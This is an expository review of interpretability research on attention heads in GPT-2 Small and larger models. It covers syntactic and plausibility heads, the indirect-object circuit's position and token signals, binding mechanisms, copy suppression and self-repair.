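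Ryu counted a head as sensitive to plausibility if "shattered" gave more attention to the plausible noun in over 70% of comparisons, both for the grammatical object and for the unrelated noun. Ryu reports that 18 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads passed, though the published list has 19 entries. They range from the first layer to the eleventh and include 4.3, apparently the head that McGee and Blank chose as their subject specialist.

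Three of the heads are in the first layer, where a head can use only tokens and their positions. The nouns were in the same positions in each version, so a preference for "plate" over "letter" in these heads must come from token identity. "Plausibility" in later heads could involve more than token identity, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

Removing the 18 heads showed that they affect the prediction. In the full model, a plausible object made "shattered" about 4.8 bits less surprising. Without these heads, the difference fell to 0.8 bits and was no longer statistically significant. Removing 18 random heads also reduced it, but only to 2.4 bits on average.

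Most of the loss came from one head, 0.10, which matters for prediction in general. Removing it alone raised the model's average surprisal on a Hans Christian Andersen story from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per token, while removing almost any other single head changed it by less than 0.1. So a head can pass a test for plausibility and affect the model's use of plausibility without being specialized for it.

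### What happens without the grammatical heads?

A high dependency score shows only where a head attends. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) also examines the OV circuit to test whether a head that attends to one word of a dependency raises the logit of the other word. Researchers have to remove or change such a head to find out whether the model depends on it.

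Voita and colleagues trained their translation models to work with as few heads as possible. Removing 38 of one model's 48 encoder heads had very little effect on translation quality, and the syntactic and positional heads were removed last. This is evidence that both kinds are useful, but it doesn't show that the syntactic heads are useful because they follow grammar.

A more specific test is whether removing the heads for one relation affects only that relation. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) ran this test on a model trained to transform sentences. For many relations, blocking the relevant heads' attention to a prefix before the sentence reduced accuracy on that relation. Blocking the same number of random heads, or heads for other relations, had very little effect, so general damage to the model does not explain the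 drop.

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, intervened on much larger sets of heads in three models with causal masks. They scored heads on both direct and two-step dependency links. In "He sat on the chair", "chair" depends on "sat" and "on" depends on "chair", so "sat" has a direct link to "chair" and a two-step link to "on". They then flattened the attention of the top 10% of heads, keeping the weight on the first token and spreading the rest evenly over the other available tokens.

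They measured the effect with two benchmarks. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context. These are the drops in accuracy for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in percentage points:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
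|---|---|---|
| Best for "sat"–"chair" | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best for "sat"–"on" | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening equally many random heads. Sashida and colleagues conclude that models use both direct and two-step links. But distance could explain much of the difference between the two kinds of link. By their counts, the two words are neighbours in about 48% of the "sat"–"on" pairs and only 2% of the "sat"–"chair" pairs. The "sat"–"on" heads are therefore likely to include more previous-token heads, and flattening those would also disrupt induction. That would fit the much larger drop on LAMBADA, which is not a test of grammar.

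When neighbouring words were excluded, the best head's score for "sat"–"on" links in GPT-2 XL fell from 71% to 57%, so that head does more than attend to the previous word. The evidence is weaker for links like the one between "book" and "of" in "book of science". About 85% of such pairs are neighbours, so always choosing the previous word would beat the best head's 76%, and without neighbours that score fell to 37%. The heads whose attention was flattened were chosen from the ranking that included neighbours, so comparing them with equally local heads that have low grammatical scores would be a better test than comparing them with random heads.

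Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, controlled for distance more directly. They studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". "Who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. If we replace "who" with "that", "liked" needs an object after it, such as "her". They patched activations between the two versions to find which heads carry this difference to the verb.

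In Pythia 1B, the same three heads (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) stood out as important in seven constructions, including "It was the man that the boss scared", where the displaced object is "the man" instead of "who". Sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern, although the distance between the important words was similar, so neither one particular word nor distance alone explains these results.

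Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the three heads' activations by up to 1.5. Accuracy improved or stayed the same on BLiMP's sentences with displaced objects and on some other kinds of sentences with displaced words. Verb agreement also improved when other phrases separated the subject from the verb, so the heads may have a broader grammatical function. These results are the strongest evidence here that particular heads carry grammatical information. They don't show how the heads find the displaced object, because Kumon and Yanaka didn't patch the queries and keys separately.

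There was no such shared mechanism for words like "any", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. Grammatical processing also depends on feed-forward layers. When *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed the outputs of individual components, feed-forward layers accounted for 65% of the total effect on syntactic transformations and attention for 35%.

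### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

Removing a head may damage a trained model even if the model could have learned to work without it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by intervening during BERT's training.

In normal training, attention between grammatically related words rose suddenly after about 20,000 steps, and soon afterwards accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses the sudden rise in attention and the appearance of induction heads to mark an early stage in language model training.

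The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on grammatical attention, but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective:

new loss = usual loss + λ · (sum of the largest attention weights between related words)

A positive λ discourages attention between words in a dependency, and a negative λ encourages it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

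| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for learning complex grammar, but competes with other useful strategies early in training. Suppressing it lowered BLiMP accuracy, which supports the claim that it is necessary. Encouraging it did not improve BLiMP accuracy and made the loss much worse, so more of it isn't always better. The small benefit of brief suppression faded in longer runs.

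Distance is a confound here too, because related words are often neighbours and the penalty therefore also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues note that it pushes the model to disregard proximity. Some of the lost grammatical ability could therefore come from losing local attention in general. Training a model with a similar penalty on attention between neighbouring words that are not in a dependency would help separate the two effects.

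## How are order of mention and token identity separated inside a working circuit?

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary" and "John" form the subject of the first clause, but only "Mary" makes sense as the next word. A model could rule out "John" by token identity, because "John" is the repeated token, or by order of mention, because the repeated name is the second of the two. GPT-2 Small uses both. Wang and colleagues measured them separately, using edited sentences in which the two would rule out different names.

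### The heads that find "Mary"

Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, with the names in either order. GPT-2 Small assigned the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, averaged 3.56.

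They found a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work. Its main path runs through four kinds of head:

| Heads | Destination | Main source | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 3.0) | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the earlier "John" was |
| Induction (5.5, 6.9) | Second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Where the earlier "John" was |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name to avoid |
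| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the second clause, which is the repeated name.

The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. That pattern doesn't show why they avoid "John". A head that avoids the token "John" would produce it, and so would a head that avoids whichever name came second. (The circuit also includes the two heads that suppress "Mary".)

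The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John" because of their queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced what the four S-inhibition heads contribute to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. So they reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John" without attending to it much.

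If the circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned the already repeated name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

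### Reversing one signal at a time

The output of the S-inhibition heads could contain a token signal ("avoid John"), a position signal ("avoid the second name"), or both. On an ordinary sentence, both signals lead to the same choice. Wang and colleagues separated them by running the model on edited sentences, recording the output of the four heads, and patching it into the run on the original sentence.

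Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses both signals, because the repeated name is now "Mary", which came first. Combining these three edits gives every case in the table, including one where only the token signal is reversed.

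The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in the original sentence:

| Sentence supplying the patch | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul gave | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
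| John and Mary … John gave | Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul gave | Reversed | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Reversing only the token signal halves the model's preference for "Mary", while reversing only the position signal makes the model prefer "John", even though the patched heads have processed a sentence in which "John" is the name to avoid. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary", and the name movers attend to "John" and copy it.

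The fitted values come from a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the token variable is 0 for random names. The sum is within 0.45 of every measured value, so the two signals seem to act almost independently. Order of mention has more than twice the effect of token identity.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) replicated the result in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, using new sentences but leaving out the random-name condition. Their fit was 0.048 + 2.005 · position + 0.768 · token, which gives order of mention a slightly larger share of the effect than in the original experiment.

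### First name, nearest name or name before "and"?

"Position" could still mean several things, but Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching in activations from sentences with a longer prefix. The longer prefix moved every name later in the text but didn't change the distance between the two mentions of "John". The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after.

They suspected that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions. But swapping "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" changes both that distance and the order of mention. It also changes which name is followed by "and", because all 15 templates join the names with that word.

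A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into a few features, most of which people can interpret. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used these networks on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small to describe the position signal more exactly. They concluded that the signal encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after "and", rather than the name's absolute or relative position.

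This fits the induction heads' attention to the word after the first "John". That word is "and" if the first clause has "John and Mary", but a verb such as "went" if it has "Mary and John". An induction head that passes on information about this word would therefore distinguish between the two orders without measuring distance.

### Induction heads that act as pointers

Normally, an induction head that attends to "went" should promote "went" as the next word. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use its output to locate the first "John".

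Wang and colleagues patched the combined output of the induction and duplicate-token heads. When the patch came from sentences with a changed position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the patch came from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. So these heads mainly pass on where the earlier mention was, not which name it was. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

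These heads also pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, so the label is correct, but it doesn't describe how later heads use their output. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the pointer is encoded, and they left out some checks of these heads' weights.

### Looking for the position signal in one direction

Patching the S-inhibition heads replaces everything they write. To isolate the position signal, researchers can replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If a is the activation in the original run, b is the activation in the other run, and v is a direction of length one, then:

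patched activation = a + ((b − a) · v) v

Distributed alignment search finds the direction v by training it to change the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can change the output this way even if the model doesn't normally use it.

Their example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is x. The first value has no effect on it, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

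Suppose x is 1, and we patch from a run where x is 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the difference in the first value to switch on the second, which never happens in a normal run, but the output is the same as we would expect if the first two values stored x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

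| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 feed-forward activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| All the layer 8 feed-forward activations | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries cannot read | 127.5% |
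| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

Most of the feed-forward direction's effect comes from a component that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole activation slightly increases the preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. These results make it very doubtful that the model stores the position signal there.

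The residual-stream direction is much more convincing. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

### Is the misleading direction really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the feed-forward result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion can also reject a plainly correct direction.

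The example uses the same three-value network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the third value, which does carry x. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect seems to have gone.

Patching along a direction requires lengthening the remaining vector back to length one, which this calculation doesn't do. If we do that, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the correct direction passes the test. But the misleading direction passes too, because this network has only one direction that can affect its single output. The example therefore shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

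Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The feed-forward direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that if the correct name's probability dropped from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50%, but the prediction would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component can matter without changing the prediction by itself.

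The two groups disagree more about what to call an "illusion" than about how GPT-2 Small works. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended change in about 70% of cases, while one in the feed-forward activations did so in only 4%. Both results support the conclusion that the position signal reaches the name movers mainly through the residual stream.

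The evidence for the position and token signals is stronger than the evidence for which heads carry them. Mueller and colleagues found that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together best fitted the position signal, and they assigned the token signal to 8.10, but 7.9 alone fitted the token signal just as well. Even with trained directions inside the heads, the typical error was about 1.5 logits, which is large compared with the signals. Wu and colleagues could not control the position signal from any single head in layer 8.

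### More than two names

When a prompt contains only two names, a model can identify the right one by whether it came first or second. Longer lists are a harder test of whether models retrieve words by position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of clauses such as "Ann loves ale", followed by a question about one of them. To answer, the model has to track which words belong together, a task researchers call binding.

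Earlier studies had mostly explained this with a positional mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two others. If the fourth clause is "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves, the mechanisms work as follows:

- The positional mechanism identifies the fourth clause as the relevant one, then retrieves the food from the fourth clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word "Tim" to retrieve the food bound to "Tim".
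- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which it got from an earlier step, and retrieves "tea" if that word is in the context.

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism useful for questions like "Who loves tea?", even though the mechanism seems roundabout. Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the model can't add information about "tea" to the vector at "Tim" and search for it there later. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Tim" in the vector at "tea", retrieve that pointer when "tea" appears in the question, and use it to find "Tim".

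On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed a second prompt, the counterfactual, to make them disagree:

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

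The experiment copied the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual into the run on the original. If the copied vector encodes "second clause", the model should answer "jam", the food in the original's second clause. If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

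### A mixture that depends on place in the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this experiment on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from clauses close to the predicted one, so the models still had an approximate position signal.

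The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise than the positional one. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first, as expected from the causal mask. The positional mechanism also became less reliable as lists grew from 3 to 20 clauses, which probably explains why studies with two or three clauses found that position was enough. The strong position signal in the two-name circuit may therefore be less useful in a longer list.

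Gur-Arieh and colleagues found further evidence for the distinction by blocking attention in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier copy and the token after that copy. When the task relied on the reflexive mechanism, doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When it relied on the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the queried word couldn't attend to any of the listed items in any layer. The lexical mechanism can use the queried word directly, without first fetching a pointer as the reflexive one must.

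They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the answer in clause i:

logit(i) = w_P · N(i; P, σ) + w_L · [i = L] + w_R · [i = R]

P, L and R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the clauses match and 0 otherwise. The weights w_L and w_R also depend on the selected clause.

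For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that always chose clause P scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every clause the same probability. Another version, which used all three mechanisms but replaced the bell curve with a single sharp choice, scored about 0.85.

The 95% agreement is impressive for such a simple formula, but it applies to probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of P, L and R, not to individual answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to only two of the nine models. Adding filler sentences between the clauses also changed the balance between the mechanisms. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no position information remained for the first half of the list apart from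 the first clause.

These experiments patched the whole vector at the last token, so they avoid the problem with misleading directions, but they don't show which heads carry each signal.

### A pointer or a finished answer?

The counterfactual had one remaining confound, because its correct answer, "pie", is also the word the reflexive mechanism should retrieve after the patch. If the model had already predicted "pie" by the patched layer, the patch would carry that prediction across, and the output would be the same as if the model had followed a pointer.

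Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the confound by replacing "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. A finished prediction should still make the model answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" should fail because it has nothing in the original to point to.

Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector therefore contains a pointer at the first of these layers and the answer itself at the next. The first result can't be explained by the model avoiding answers that aren't in the context, because it gave such an answer after the second patch.

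## How can a head follow what the model is about to predict?

Earlier layers can write a provisional prediction into the residual stream, and a later head can use it to determine where to attend. The best-studied example is head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues call its algorithm copy suppression, which explains much but not all of what the head does.

### Copy suppression in three steps

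In "All's fair in love and", copy suppression works as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. At " and", they predict " love".
2. L10H7 attends from " and" to " love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of " love", so other tokens, such as " war", become more likely.

McDougall and colleagues give these examples from web text:

| Text so far | Early prediction, and the token L10H7 attends to | Actual next token |
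|---|---|---|
| "… Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | " Adobe" | " passwords" |
| "… tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | " Beijing" | " Northeastern" |
| "… successfully stopped cocaine and" | " cocaine" | " alcohol" |

Distance doesn't predict where the head attends, since " cocaine" is one token before the current token and " Beijing" is four tokens before it. The current token's identity doesn't predict it either. In the second example, the current token is " in", which also appears earlier in the text. A duplicate-token head would attend to that earlier " in", but L10H7 attends to " Beijing".

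To check how typical these examples are, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if the source token met three conditions:

- It was among the ten tokens the model considered most likely just before L10H7.
- It was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most.
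- It was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

In their sample, 80% of cases met all three.

### Changing the prediction but not the text

If attention depends on the prediction, it should change when the prediction changes, even if the text stays the same. Suppose the attention score of " love" is twice the strength of the model's prediction of " love", and the other three tokens in " fair in love and" score 0:

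| Strength of the prediction | Score of " love" | Weight on " love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The tokens, their positions and their grammatical roles are the same in every row, so none of them can explain the change.

We can actually run this experiment on the sentences about Mary and John, because L10H7 and L11H10 suppress the name that the name movers promote. McDougall and colleagues kept the sentence the same but replaced what these two heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about other people. Both heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

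The preference for "Mary" therefore comes from the name movers' output. That output could contain other information about "Mary" besides the prediction, so McDougall and colleagues also isolated its component along the unembedding vector for "Mary". The more of this component they added to the two heads' query input, the more the heads attended to "Mary".

### Matching a prediction to a token

We can also look for this behaviour in the QK circuit's weights. If the model strongly predicts a token t, the residual stream usually has a large component along u_t, the vector for t in the unembedding matrix. We can therefore write the vector at the destination as:

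xᵢ = c u_t + r

Here c is the strength of the prediction and r is everything else.

For the source, McDougall and colleagues use the token's effective embedding, which is the output of the first feed-forward layer when it receives only that token's embedding. Later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on this vector more than on the original embedding. If m_s is the effective embedding of source token s, the attention score is:

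score = (c u_tᵀ W_QK m_s + rᵀ W_QK m_s) / √d

The first term compares the predicted token with the source token. Computing u_tᵀ W_QK m_s for every pair of tokens gives a 50,257 × 50,257 table. If the head does copy suppression, the largest number in each row should be where s and t are the same token. This was true for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

L10H7 might instead match any two similar vectors, a possibility to rule out because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, apart from some rescaling. It would then attend to copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does.

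McDougall and colleagues tested this by using embeddings as queries too, so that the query represented the current token instead of the predicted one. They ran the same tests on L3H0, a known duplicate-token head. These are the median ranks of the matching token among all possible source tokens:

| Query | L10H7 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding (predicted token) | 1 | 1,910–1,937 |
| Embedding (current token) | 64–79 | 2 |

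The ranges cover slightly different versions of the embedding. L10H7 matches predicted tokens best, and L3H0 matches current tokens best. A rank of 64–79 out of 50,257 is still high, so L10H7 may also have a weaker tendency to attend to copies of the current token.

Few heads would pass this test by accident. For the name movers, the best median rank with any combination of queries and keys was 561. In an earlier version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues also ran the test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly reduce the model's prediction of the correct name in the name sentences.

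Layer order also matters, because a head can only follow a prediction formed before its own layer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies a token while another attends to the same token and suppresses it. The two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. It must find the token some other way, even though its attention pattern looks like copy suppression.

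### What the head suppresses

McDougall and colleagues tested the OV circuit much as Wang and colleagues had tested it on names, but used the effective embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. In web text, the same was true of 78.24% of the source tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as " of" and " the". This makes sense if the head corrects unwarranted copying, because seeing " the" once is little reason to expect it as the next word.

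The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the source token. In a text about America's private prisons, the model starts to predict " prison" after "the biggest private". L10H7 attends to the earlier " prisons" and lowers the logit of " prison".

In 42% of the cases from web text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as a different form of the word or the same word with a capital letter. An analyst who looked only for exact matches between the prediction and the text would miss these cases.

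### Why it can look like an induction head

On repeated random text, copy suppression and induction can produce the same attention pattern. If " purple lamp" appeared earlier and the model reaches " purple" again, the induction heads attend to the earlier " lamp" and raise its logit. By layer 10 the model is predicting " lamp", so L10H7 also attends to the earlier " lamp", but lowers its logit.

An induction head attends to " lamp" because " purple" is repeated, while L10H7 attends to it because the model is about to predict " lamp". The same may happen in the " Beijing" example, where " Beijing" came right after an earlier " in".

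Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. These became known as anti-induction heads, a name that suggests they detect repeated sequences themselves. McDougall and colleagues suspected that they were instead copy suppressors responding to the induction heads' predictions.

McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several families of models on how much they lowered the prediction of the repeated token in random text, and on how much they lowered the prediction of the correct name in the name sentences. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and they report that L10H7 had the highest score of any head on each. The two tasks have little in common except that the model correctly predicts a token already in the text, so a single rule is a good explanation for both effects.

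Copy suppression may not explain every anti-induction head. When McDougall and colleagues measured copy suppression on ordinary web text, they found some heads that did either copy suppression or anti-induction, but not both. A more direct test would be to remove the induction heads' output and check whether a supposed anti-induction head still attends to the same token.

### Backup heads do the opposite

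When researchers remove the name movers from GPT-2 Small, several later heads start to promote "Mary" in their place. Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers. Like L10H7, they respond to the name movers' output, but in the opposite direction:

| Kind of head | Response when the name movers promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression (L10H7, L11H10) | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
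| Backup (such as L10H2, L10H10, L11H2) | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers therefore makes the copy-suppression heads attend to "Mary" less and the backup heads attend to it more. Both changes raise the probability the model gives to "Mary", which partly offsets the effect of removing the name movers.

The weights show the same contrast. McDougall and colleagues took what a name mover writes when it copies a name, used it as the query of a later head, and ranked 141 names by attention score, from highest to lowest. If the query had no relation to the copied name, that name's median rank would be about 71. Its median rank was 1 for L10H7 and L11H10, but between 136 and 141 for the three backup heads in the table, so a name mover's output lowers the backup heads' attention to the copied name relative to other names.

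It's less clear that backup heads respond to the prediction itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output along the "Mary" unembedding vector, most backup heads hardly changed, so they must be responding mainly to something else the name movers write.

### How attention repairs a damaged model

This kind of compensation is called self-repair, and it can make an important head look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57.

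To find out which components were responsible, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers:

share of self-repair = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of these changes over all later components

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. They suppressed "Mary" less, rather than starting to promote it, because the prediction they were suppressing was weaker.

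A copy-suppression head is easy to notice in an undamaged model because it already lowers the correct name's score, but a backup head may do almost nothing until the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much more removing each one mattered once the name movers were gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.94 at finding the eight known backup heads, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the undamaged model.

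Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't really a reaction to damage. In their view, later components always oppose the signal to some degree, and removing the signal just releases that opposition. They tested this by changing the output of name movers L9H6 and L9H9 gradually, from its normal value to its value in the same sentence with the names exchanged. They then fitted a straight line to each later head's contribution:

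contribution = constant + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the exchanged signal. A negative γ means the head opposes the name movers. Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 followed such a line, all with negative γ. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest.

We would expect this from copy suppression. If attention depends on the strength of the prediction, a slightly weaker prediction should lead to slightly less suppression, with no need for a separate mechanism that turns on when something breaks.

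Ahmad and colleagues also compared the name movers' output weights with each later head's query, key and value weights. Heads whose query weights were better aligned with the name movers tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They found no such relation for keys or values. Ten heads are a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if the prediction affects what a head attends to, since it should do so through the head's queries.

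L11H10 did not fit a straight line at first, apparently because L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" first, which leaves L11H10 less to suppress. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10 followed a line too, and its slope became almost four times as steep.

These results support the view that copy suppression is always active, but they don't show that all self-repair works this way. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), some self-repair comes from LayerNorm. Removing a head's output can reduce the number that LayerNorm divides by, which amplifies the remaining logits without any change in attention.

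### How much of the head does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of L10H7's effect remained when they restricted it to copy suppression. They used two restrictions:

- The attention restriction keeps the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model considers most likely to come next. It replaces the output from all other sources with an average.
- The output restriction keeps only the part of each source's output that lowers that source token's own logit.

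They compared the model's predictions before and after each change using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

effect preserved = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head / divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

For example, if removing the head causes a divergence of 0.10 and restricting it causes a divergence of 0.02, the restriction preserves 80% of the effect. A separate experiment recalculated the attention itself, using only the part of the query input along each source token's unembedding vector. These are the results on web text:

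| What McDougall and colleagues kept | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Attention restriction only | 95.2% |
| Output restriction only | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted-token direction | 25% |
| The same, with refinements | 61% |

The 76.9% is impressive for one simple rule applied to ordinary text. But the 95.2% isn't the share of the head's attention that the prediction explains, because the attention restriction keeps the head's real attention weights and only discards the output from unlikely tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 50 sources would remain, and the head could be attending to any of them for another reason.

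The same restrictions preserve more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scores as high as L10H7. Many late heads probably attend to likely next words, whether to promote or suppress them, so an effect that survives the attention restriction is not very specific evidence of copy suppression.

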